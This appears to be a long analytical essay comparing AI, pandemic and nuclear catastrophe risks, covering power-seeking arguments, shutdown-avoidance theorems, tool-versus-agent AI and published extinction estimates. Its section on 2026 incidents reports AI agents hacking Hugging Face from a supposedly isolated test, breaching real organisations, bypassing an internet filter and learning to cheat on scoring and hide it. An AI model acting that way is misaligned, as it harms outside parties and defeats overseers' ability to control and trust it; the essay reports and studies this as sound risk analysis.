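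The Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), an official review of the pandemic, counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 influenza pandemic. They had produced 16 reports, but governments never carried out most of the recommendations. One commission had proposed spending an extra $4.5 billion a year and estimated that pandemics could cost more than $6 trillion over the century, or about $60 billion a year. The spending would therefore pay for itself if it prevented one-thirteenth of the losses.

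COVID-19 changed this less than one might expect. In *No Time to Gamble* (2024), Clark and Johnson Sirleaf, who had led the panel, found "a dangerous lack of progress" on its recommendations. GPMB's *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage* (May 2026) concluded that the world was no safer. Mpox vaccines took almost two years to reach poor countries with outbreaks, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines, and development aid had fallen to its lowest level since 2009.

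Narayanan and Kapoor blame voters, who they think reward politicians for disaster relief but not for preparation. If they are right, the evidence that preparedness is neglected also suggests that the neglect is hard to change. Another panel giving the same advice would probably achieve little, but private donors could pay for some measures without waiting for governments.

It is also unclear which preparations work. The Independent Panel found that none of the main measures of national preparedness predicted how well countries coped with COVID-19. The United States scored highest overall on one of them, the Global Health Security Index, but did badly on public confidence in government. The panel thinks the scores gave too little weight to trust, political leadership and the ability to adapt quickly, which are much harder to buy than equipment.

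### AI as an amplifier

Narayanan and Kapoor think cybersecurity is even worse off than pandemic preparedness, because its specialists have no tradition of modelling catastrophes. Companies keep everyday losses manageable, but markets underprice rare disasters that would hurt everyone. The insurance market Lloyd's has excluded severe state-backed cyberattacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. Five years ago, before AI was a factor, Narayanan was telling his students at Princeton that cascading failures might bring down nearly the whole internet for a long time.

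In their view, AI makes these existing weaknesses more dangerous, and the remedy is to fix them. They therefore object to treating AI's contribution to biological danger as an alignment problem. An AI system that does exactly what its user intends would still help a user who intended to make a weapon. Alignment also does nothing about the freely available design tools, so a funder who counted all alignment spending as biosecurity would overestimate how well protected people were.

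This argument also favours a broad movement, since hospital planners and network engineers can help without believing in superintelligence. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly recommends judging every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that public attention is less even-handed. Over the summer, swarms of OpenAI's agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, but this produced far fewer headlines than Coxon's resignation and his predictions of extinction.

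People who expect a superintelligence can reply, using Soares's point about adversaries, that it would look for whatever stored food and secure networks had left unprotected. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, disputes that people can keep AI under control without aligning it and rejects treating "speculative" risks as a lower priority.

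Narayanan and Kapoor defended both ideas in an earlier AI Snake Oil essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They called superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent concept. They expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do great harm if it never came. The two sides can therefore agree about vaccines but disagree about whether there will be an adversary that vaccines cannot stop.

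Resilience might still help against AI systems somewhere between today's agents and a superintelligence. Better security would have obstructed the swarm that attacked Hugging Face, and it could give people time to notice and shut down a stronger system. It would help much less against a system better than every defender at finding weaknesses. The more likely someone thinks such a system is, the more of their budget should go to alignment or to preventing anyone from building it.

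### Who should decide

Cremer and Kemp also object that the field's priorities rest on values that few people share, which would be a problem even if the experts' estimates were accurate. These include the belief that a technologically advanced future could contain enormous numbers of happy beings, and that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe. Under Bostrom's definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without much new technology would count as such a catastrophe, even though many people would be glad to live in it.

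Values of this kind can affect which remedies researchers consider as well as which risks they rank first. Cremer and Kemp noticed that their colleagues often supported bans on dangerous biological research but seldom suggested stopping AI. They suspected the reason was that AI is central to the future those colleagues want. This complaint is less fair now than it was in 2021, because Yudkowsky and others now demand a halt. Cremer and Kemp also fear that a small group convinced it is preventing extinction could justify extreme measures. Bostrom has discussed a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones so that officials can stop anyone about to use a catastrophic technology.

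They propose separating research on what could cause a catastrophe from debate about which futures are worth having, recruiting people with more varied beliefs, and submitting policy recommendations to citizens' assemblies. They cite work suggesting that diverse groups can solve problems better than more uniform groups whose members are individually better judges. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise criticises AI safety for keeping its discussions among researchers, executives and policymakers.

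One answer is that society as a whole already spends money on many things, so a small community with unusual priorities does little harm and may help by funding what others ignore. This argument defends how donors spend their own money better than it defends their influence over governments. People with quite different values might also rank the risks the same way if they thought extinction was likely within their lifetimes. A democratic procedure would not guarantee diversification either, since an informed assembly could decide to spend nearly everything on reducing one risk.

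A citizens' assembly could also decide to give AI very little priority. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Gallup polls in which only about half a percent of people name AI or advancing computer technology as the most important issue. They also believe that voters neglect preparedness, whereas Cremer and Kemp expect voters to refuse to tolerate risks that might kill them. Both could be right if people judge differently after studying a subject together than they do in an election. Cremer and Kemp report that citizens often become more concerned and readier to act after deliberating, and climate assemblies have recommended sweeping changes. But those assemblies did not have to choose between climate change and other catastrophes.

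## Whether generality adds a danger of its own

The case for prioritising AGI assumes that a general system is more than a collection of capable narrow ones. If so, AGI could endanger people in ways that no narrow system can, and those dangers need separate work. Otherwise, AGI is one more dual-use technology, usable for good or harm. Regulators could then treat its hacking skills like any other hacking tool, and its knowledge of biology like the protein-design models that biologists already use.

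A strong chess program makes moves that nobody can predict, but it only plays chess. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) treats this predictable range of behaviour as the mark of narrow AI, even when its results are surprising. General-purpose models lack this limit. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to produce text, and it turned out to have many abilities that its trainers had neither intended nor foreseen.

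An unpredictable range of abilities is a reason for caution, but it does not show that anything would go badly wrong. People who fear AGI usually make that case with an argument about power.

### Why an AI might seek power

Yudkowsky listed the steps of his case and asked the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) which he denied. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Caplan agreed that AIs are not automatically nice, but found the rest of the wording too full of jargon to judge.

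Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful. Money, computing power and staying switched on help with nearly any plan. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips could make them out of people's atoms, even though it does not hate people.

Generality matters here because a means to an end, such as money, is useful only to a system that can do something with it. Money does not help a chess program win, so making the program better at chess will never lead it to seek money. A system that can write software, trade and negotiate could use money to get almost anything else.

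The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has built these ideas into an argument about what will happen by 2070, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out in six steps:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use.
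4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the argument conflates three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will therefore pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the others. Money would help Thorstad reach many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

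He makes a similar point about misalignment. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned by the usual definitions, but harmless. A catastrophe requires an AI that hardly minds disempowering people, or one that values some other goal enough to do it anyway.

Training can produce the wrong goal, as in Yudkowsky's story about smiling faces, and researchers have seen harmless versions of this in simple systems. In one experiment, they wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to how high the top of the red brick was. It learned to stand the red brick on end. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys when they were plentiful and ignored the chests. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines the same sort of mistake on a huge scale, with an AI told to cure cancer as fast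 as possible giving everyone tumours so that it can run more trials.

Thorstad thinks language models are much less likely to make such mistakes, because they understand what people mean by their instructions. He put Russell's scenario to GPT-4o, which refused to give anyone tumours and explained why that would be wrong. He adds that no known case of a badly learned goal comes close to the scale of a catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems.

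The GPT-4o test is weak evidence because the model is old and only had to describe what it would do. An agent that was rewarded for results in training and then works for days towards one may behave quite differently from a chatbot answering a question about ethics. But Thorstad's distinction still holds, because even plenty of evidence that AI agents cut corners would not show that they would disempower humanity.

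### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing in 2021. Thorstad explains their model, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards. The definition subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power should reflect only what the agent can still bring about. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. A state therefore has a lot of power if it is a good starting point for many different goals.

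Suppose one state offers copies of all the futures that a second state offers, and perhaps more. Turner and colleagues proved that at least as many ways of reshuffling the rewards make the first state more powerful than the second as make it less powerful. By a similar theorem, moving to the state with more options tends to be the best choice.

A simplified case shows why this matters for switching an AI off. An agent that cares only about where it ends up can either shut down or stay on and go to any of three rooms. It could rank these four outcomes in 24 ways, and shutting down comes first in only six. In the other 18, the agent does better by staying on. With 99 rooms, it does better by staying on in 99% of the rankings. Turner and colleagues conjectured that far-sighted agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

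Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of conquest. Power in the theorem's sense is just a good position from which to pursue one's goals, which an agent devoted to saving whales would also want. He cites another philosopher, Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

Another of Thorstad's objections replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Agents might really go, which would give engineers an easy way to make them safe. Or a sensible agent might see that Dreamland is much the same as being off. In that case, the number of states on each side is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and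 the original argument about shutdown depended on that number.

Thorstad's deepest objection is that we cannot work out which goals an agent is likely to have by counting the possible ones. In his example, he would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. He could commit many other crimes against her, and each one adds to the number of possible value systems that favour crime. None of them makes him more likely to be a criminal, because his values came from his upbringing and not from a random draw.

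This seems right, and it makes the question one about training rather than mathematics. The theorem is no cause for alarm if training reliably teaches AI systems to care about people, but the comparison with a decent upbringing fails if training often rewards cheating. Researchers therefore have to examine how companies train their systems.

### Whether people could stop such a system

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* came out more than a year before Thorstad's paper and deals with different objections. One is that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can still intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised simply not building a doomsday computer. Other critics point out that a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until machines ran the whole economy, because it would need them to supply its electricity and chips. Eric Schmidt,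 the former head of Google, once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried.

According to the paper, any checkpoint that comes after a superintelligence exists is unlikely to work. Such a system could copy itself to many places, make itself essential to power grids and banks, or persuade people to help it. Deciding not to build one is more promising, but people would have to recognise in time that they were about to build something dangerous, and then cooperate to prevent it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that Aguirre co-founded, asked AI laboratories to pause for six months, and none did.

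This is a reasonable answer to Schmidt, but it relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence. A system that is better than people at nearly everything, including persuasion and planning, will by assumption be hard to stop. The reply applies less to systems that are strong in some ways and clumsy in others. It also concerns what a superintelligence could do, so it doesn't address Thorstad's doubt that one would want to.

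Another objection is that AI is dangerous only because people are reckless, malicious or short-sighted, so society should work on those failings and needn't study AI takeovers. The paper replies that several groups of researchers might create a danger together even if each acts sensibly. Critics could call that a human failing too, but by that standard every technological disaster comes from human failings, and the advice to reduce them doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

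### Tools that only advise

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in 2012 that an AI could be very capable without being an agent. In a passage quoted in *Tools versus agents*, he says that a tool and an agent both start by calculating, from the available data, which action would most increase some quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool shows it to the user along with its likely effects and some alternatives. If someone asked for a way to prevent human suffering, the AI might come up with two plans, to cure all diseases or to kill everyone. If the AI were a tool, a person could reject the second plan before it was carried out.

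*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* records that Karnofsky's main example was Google Maps. The software plans routes far better than he does, but it only displays them, and the driver decides where to go. He criticised the Singularity Institute for neglecting the distinction between displaying a plan and acting on it.

Yudkowsky (2012) gave the institute's answer in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, arguing that a planner good enough to matter would be nothing like Google Maps. It could not check every possible plan, so its suggestions would depend on which plans its methods happened to find. Computer scientists took 30 years to find a program that solves any Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves. A machine that improved on such work would have to do original research and write its own software, even if it only ever showed the user a recommendation.

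The user might also be unable to judge the recommendation. If the machine outputs a DNA sequence for a protein that is meant to cure cancer, nobody can tell from reading the sequence whether it will work. Programmers could reward the machine for explanations that people understand and that turn out to be accurate, but a commenter showed how that could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine's answer is that he will soon die whatever he does. He then kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

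The suicide story is contrived, but checking expert advice is a familiar problem, and it arises even if the machine has no aims of its own. Aguirre describes a chief executive whose AI repeatedly gives good advice, too fast and in too much detail for any person to follow. Competitors use similar systems, so an executive who ignored the advice would fall behind. The executive may end up only clicking "yes". Thorstad's objections do not apply to this way of losing control, because it does not require an AI that seeks power.

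A little earlier, a commenter on *against "AI risk"* had expected that by 2022 people would have problem-solving software with no will of its own, which would make them so capable that a self-directed AI would have no advantage. Wei Dai replied that a self-directed AI might work out which arguments would make someone abandon their values. Another commenter suggested asking the software for equally convincing counter-arguments. Wei Dai wondered what "equally convincing" could mean, unless it meant leaving the reader's mind as it was. He admitted that a person with a superhuman tool could manipulate others in the same way. He thought this strengthened his case, because it meant that AI without a will was not safe either.

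### Why companies build agents anyway

Karnofsky expected developers to prefer tools, because most software seemed to him to work that way. Yudkowsky answered that people notice the software that asks for their opinion and overlook the rest. For example, a computer rearranges its memory without asking, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds.

The writer Gwern Branwen developed this point in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool's advice has no effect until a person reads it and acts on it. People are slow and expensive, so a company that lets its software act will often beat one that doesn't. Branwen also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem should learn more than one that can't.

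This has largely proved correct. The leading companies now sell agents, and Anthropic advertised Fable 5.2 partly by having it coordinate more than 1,000 agents. Anyone who wants AI to remain a tool has to persuade or compel companies to give up something profitable.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler proposed another alternative, in which general capability comes from a large collection of AI services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking a proof. Some services would develop new ones as people needed them, so the collection could eventually do anything an AGI could. AI would still speed up AI research, but no single system would have to hold long-term goals of its own or rewrite itself.

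Today's industry resembles this picture in some ways. Companies rent out their models for millions of separate jobs, and most of those jobs end within minutes or hours, though they are getting longer. But the same few general models, rather than a great variety of specialised systems, do nearly all of the work, so a bad habit that one model learns in training can turn up in all of that model's jobs at once.

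### Aguirre's line

Aguirre proposes stopping short of AGI. He thinks the greatest danger lies in systems that combine autonomy, generality and high intelligence. Companies could still build powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties. His main legal tool is strict liability, under which a developer pays for any harm its system causes, even if the developer was not careless. A company could avoid this liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control.

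| System | What it lacks | Liability in Aguirre's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous AI that matches or exceeds top experts at nearly everything | Nothing | Strict, and in some cases criminal liability for individuals |
| Self-driving car | Generality | Existing vehicle rules, with no added liability |
| Personal assistant of limited ability | High intelligence | Ordinary, based on fault |
| Expert system that answers questions but cannot act | Autonomy | Ordinary, based on fault |
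| Go-playing program | Autonomy and generality | Ordinary, and easier to qualify for |

He wants limits on computation to back up the liability rules. No more than 10^27 arithmetic operations should go into any AI output, including those used to train the model, and no system should run faster than 10^20 operations per second. Regulators could enforce these limits because a handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips. The chips could contain locks like those that disable stolen phones, and stop working unless a regulator kept renewing their licence.

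These limits are meant to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and they still allow much of the AI that falls short of it. Aguirre roughly estimates that a model needs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations per second to handle text as fast as a person, and his speed limit is at least 10,000 times higher. He accepts that limits on computation probably wouldn't prevent an AGI strong enough to disrupt society, so he adds the liability rules.

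Drawing the line is difficult because all three properties come in degrees. Aguirre's plan partly avoids this by making developers prove that their systems fall on the safe side, so legislators don't need a perfect definition of AGI. But the threat of damages works best for harms after which courts still function and victims can still sue. Aguirre says that liability is the wrong way to prevent large-scale disasters, and he wants regulators to license the most capable systems before anyone develops them.

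Enforcing the limit would be even harder. Aguirre concedes that improving one property tends to improve the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. Often this takes only a fairly simple program that passes the model's answers to other software and feeds the results back.

Better methods would also make limits on computation less effective. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a limit of 10^27 operations would have to drop to about 10^25 after five years to keep the abilities of permitted systems at the same level. That is roughly half of what OpenAI is thought to have used to train GPT-4.

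Aguirre also wants to combine limited AI components into larger systems that people can understand and supervise, and he cites Drexler's services as a model. But he says such a combination could be both highly general and highly capable. Only human supervision would then distinguish it from the systems he wants to prohibit, and competition gives companies a reason to supervise less.

Even so, an imperfect line might be worth having. Speed limits slow most drivers down, even though some still speed. A rule that made companies more hesitant to add autonomy to their most capable models could allow more time for research. It would not cover every serious danger, and Aguirre does not claim it would. He suggests stricter scrutiny for an AI with expert knowledge of viruses, even if it is narrow and passive.

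### The unauthorised agents of 2026

For most of this debate, nobody had a general-purpose agent to observe. Then, between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its incident report of August 2026. It had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated.

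METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' activity seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring system worked, and less at stealing the answers.

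Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some of them as early as April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter on internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the training run and paused other work on its most capable models.

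In November, two writers argued in the Breakthrough Journal that such incidents were failures of testing and security. They have long criticised environmentalists for predicting technological catastrophe, and they claim no expertise in AI. They see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, OpenAI's training had rewarded cheating that went unnoticed, so the agents learned to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, put them in a poorly secured environment and deliberately turned off the safeguards it uses in its products. The writers compare this to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn how it fails. They find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in products sold with reasonable safeguards.

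Much of this is convincing, and it usefully corrects talk of machines that long for freedom. But the explanation differs less from Russell's and Carlsmith's arguments than it seems to, because training that rewards the wrong thing is exactly what they worry about. Neither argument requires a machine to have a will in any deeper sense. The comparison with test flights also leaves out outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. The better behaviour of the models on sale does matter, but a company's most capable model is usually one it has not yet released.

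### What each side should have predicted

Someone who accepted the power-seeking argument at the start of 2026 should have expected agents to seek access that nobody had given them, even for ordinary tasks, and to hide what they were doing. They should also have expected this at more than one company, because the argument does not depend on the details of a particular test. Both predictions were correct. But the argument's strongest form also predicts that agents will gather far more resources than a task requires and try to keep them afterwards, which goes well beyond trying to find out how a test is scored.

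Thorstad's paper appeared in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The incidents weaken his reassurance about language models, because a model that can explain why hacking a stranger's computer is wrong may still hack one. They do not refute the paper, since he accepts that some misalignment will occur and escape notice.

If the Breakthrough Journal is right, such incidents should become rare as companies secure their tests and stop rewarding cheating, even as the models improve. If the incidents continue in well-run tests, or spread to finished products, its explanation will seem too reassuring. The incident of 20 September counts slightly against that explanation, because OpenAI had tightened its controls in August. But one case proves little, since new controls often have ordinary gaps.

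Nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack on Hugging Face, and this is the best evidence so far that general agents pose a different kind of problem from other dual-use technologies. If AGI were just another of these, we would expect harm to begin with a person who wanted to cause it. A protein-design model on a university's website, for example, does nothing until somebody uses it. But very narrow software has escaped from its makers too. In 1988 a student named Robert Morris released a small program that spread much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers.

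Morris's program could use only the few methods he had written into it, so administrators stopped it by closing those holes. If one route is closed, a general agent can look for another, write new software or ask other agents for help. Generality seems to add a danger of its own, but mainly in systems that can also act on their own. This danger began to appear before any system clearly qualified as AGI, which justifies separate research on controlling general agents, including those already in use. None of this shows that a more capable agent would try to disempower humanity, and estimates of the risk from AI depend heavily on how likely one thinks that is.

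## How large each risk is thought to be

Several groups have estimated the chance that AI, engineered pathogens or nuclear war will cause human extinction. When people estimate all three, AI usually gets the highest figure, from two and a half to nearly forty times the figure for engineered pathogens. Some panels, however, rank AI lower for mass death than for extinction. All of these estimates are judgements, because humanity has never gone extinct and there are no past cases to calculate them from.

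### Who gave the estimates

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom surveyed participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They asked how likely each of several dangers was to kill a million people, a billion people or everyone before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008) reports the median answers. Participants rated superintelligent AI and nanotechnology weapons the most likely causes of extinction, at 5% each, and put the chance of extinction from all causes at 19%. The survey was informal, its participants had chosen to spend several days on the subject, and few people would now rank nanotechnology so high.

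In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gives his personal judgement of the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years: one in ten from unaligned AI, one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 1,000 from nuclear war, and one in 10,000 from all natural hazards together. His figure for AI includes futures in which machines rule over people who are still alive.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that Ord's one-in-ten estimate already assumes a serious effort to make AI safe. McAleese's own guess was 50% for a superintelligence built in 2022, when people had done little of that work. The two estimates don't contradict each other because they assume different amounts of safety work.

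The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most elaborate of these exercises, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had been unusually good at predicting near-term events, and the rest were experts in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and related fields. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants approached the tournament's 59 questions. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and forecast again.

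The results come from *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), which defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The experts' figures below come from specialists in each risk, so AI specialists estimated the risk from AI and biologists the risk from pathogens. If one profession is more pessimistic than the other, that alone will change the ratio between the two estimates. The superforecasters' figures avoid this problem because the same people estimated every risk.

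Other surveys asked AI researchers only about AI. McAleese cites one from 2014 in which experts gave human-level AI an average 18% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and a later one in which the median answer for an extremely bad outcome was 5%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers conducted in late 2023. Their median answer for extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power was 5%, but their mean was about 16%. A few very high answers can raise the mean a lot without changing the median. For example, if nine people say 1% and one says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%.

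The table lists these estimates. A dagger (†) marks those that include futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its prospects or its power, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

| Who, when and how | Event | By | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war | AI ÷ pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2008, median of an informal survey | At least 1 million deaths | 2100 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 0.3 |
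| Same | At least 1 billion deaths | 2100 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 0.5 |
| Same | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 2% | 1% | 2.5 |
| Ord, 2020, personal judgement | Existential catastrophe † | About 2120 | 10% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 3 |
| Tournament specialists, 2022, median after debate | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 12% | 3% | 8% | 4 |
| Same | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 1% | 0.55% | 3 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022, median after debate | Death of a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% | 0.8% | 4% | 2.7 |
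| Same | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 38 |
| AI researchers, 2023, median of a survey | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power † | No date | 5% | Not asked | Not asked | – |

### How the ranking changes

The people at the Oxford conference thought an engineered pandemic was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people and twice as likely to kill a billion, but they thought AI was more likely to kill everyone. The superforecasters disagreed with them about pandemics but had a similar view of nuclear war, which they thought was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. A funder who trusted the superforecasters and thought money worked equally well in every field would start with nuclear weapons to prevent mass death and with AI to prevent extinction.

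The tournament's specialists ranked AI first on both counts. They also thought engineered pathogens were more likely than nuclear war to cause human extinction, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to do so.

Dividing a panel's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives an idea of how likely the panel thought a catastrophe was to cause extinction. The result is only rough, because different people may have supplied the two medians. For AI, the results are fairly close, at 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the specialists. For nuclear war they are 2% and 7%, and for engineered pathogens about 1% and 33%.

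The two panels therefore disagreed far more about whether an engineered plague would leave survivors than about whether an AI catastrophe would. The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction was eight times the superforecasters' for AI and a hundred times theirs for pathogens. Anyone who ranks biology close to AI as an existential risk has to agree with the specialists about pathogens or have another reason to think a plague would kill everyone.

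### Why a catastrophe may stop short of extinction

One danger can cause more expected deaths than another yet be far less likely to cause extinction. Suppose one danger has a 10% chance of killing two billion people and no chance of killing everyone, while another has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion and is otherwise harmless. The first causes 200 million expected deaths and the second 80 million, but only the second can cause extinction. Carl Shulman relied on this difference in 2012 when he ranked AI above biological risks.

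*Extinction of the human species*, an article in a Cambridge journal, adds to Soares's point about survivors. To cause extinction, a catastrophe would also have to leave the few survivors unable to feed themselves or have children, and people would have to fail to learn about the threat and respond in time.

Writers often skip these steps. In *AI could possibly end humanity*, a September 2026 *New York Times* article, Broad and Metz repeat the claim that a small amount of anthrax could end human life "if suitably distributed". The claim depends entirely on that condition, because anthrax rarely spreads between people and an attacker would have to reach everybody on Earth.

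Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, researchers at RAND, examined these obstacles for AI in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They looked at three ways an AI might try to kill everyone: nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate.

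They did not think nuclear war could cause human extinction, because there are too few warheads, though hundreds of millions or even billions of people might die. They thought causing extinction with pathogens would be extremely difficult but not impossible. A plague that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive, so an AI would have to deal with the survivors in some other way. They also thought it plausible that an AI could make the Earth uninhabitable by producing huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases.

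Vermeer and colleagues found no scenario in which AI was certain to cause human extinction, but they did not rule it out. They concluded that an AI would need to have extinction as a goal, gain control of important physical systems, keep itself running without human help, and deceive people for long enough to avoid being stopped. People can watch for these conditions. An AI that met them all would be much more capable than the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

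The Breakthrough Journal article calls this reasoning uneven, because an AI that could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet could presumably also make more warheads. This is a good objection, since counting warheads shows that today's arsenals are too small to kill everyone but reveals little about what a superintelligence could build. The greenhouse scenario has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that an AI could use vast industrial power without anyone noticing.

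They also argue that extinction is the wrong test for AI safety, because a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if many people survived. That should persuade people who care mainly about those now alive, but not people who follow Bostrom. For Bostrom's followers, the gap in the RAND study is that it covers only whether AI could kill everyone, and does not estimate the chance that AI would take permanent control and leave people alive.

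After the US Congress ordered an assessment of global catastrophic risks in 2022, RAND (2024) compared AI with asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Specialists reviewed existing evidence on how likely each hazard was, how much harm it could do and how the risk was changing. RAND concluded that human activity was likely to increase the risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change over the next decade, while the risks from asteroids and volcanoes would stay about the same. It also emphasised that AI could make the other hazards worse. This overlap makes separate percentages harder to interpret, because a nuclear war that an AI helped to start could count towards the risk from either AI or nuclear war.

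### The 17 threats of October 2026

In October 2026 news outlets reported that the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health had picked out 17 threats to humanity from hundreds. The commissioners found "extinction potential" in only two, nuclear conflict and malicious AI. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) gives the full list, which also includes smoking, high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition. Some reports described all 17 as existential, but the original publication, by Christopher Murray and colleagues in *The Lancet*, does not.

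The commissioners chose the other 15 threats for the amount of harm that policy could prevent. They measured this in disability-adjusted life years, which add up the healthy years that people lose to illness, disability and early death. For each threat, they modelled a good future and a bad one between 2025 and 2100, and treated the difference as the preventable loss. This exceeded a billion years for each of the 15, compared with about half a billion lost to COVID-19.

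Obesity ranked worst, at 23.1 billion years. The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years* (2026) puts malicious AI at 10.4 billion years and nuclear conflict at 9.35 billion, after accounting for the low probability of these two extinction threats. The figure for nuclear conflict includes 133 million deaths. If the only possible war were one that killed five billion people, preventing 133 million deaths on average would require cutting its probability by about 2.7 percentage points.

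Obesity can rank above AI on this measure because the commissioners counted losses only up to 2100 and because obesity is already making people ill. As a rough illustration, if extinction took 40 healthy years from each of eight billion people, the loss would be 320 billion years, about 14 times the avoidable loss from obesity. Counting future generations, as Bostrom does, would make the difference far larger. However, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, an accompanying editorial says the report is meant to prompt action, not to rank threats.

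The list also doesn't show whether AI is a greater danger than engineered pathogens, because the pandemic category covers only natural outbreaks and the AI category includes biological weapons made with AI. The AI category also includes loss of control to an AGI that seeks to disempower or eliminate humanity, according to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, so the word "malicious" is misleading. The commissioners left out mirror life because nobody has created it and they thought it was too early to estimate its effects. Their AI estimate does include the danger from superintelligence, which nobody has created either.

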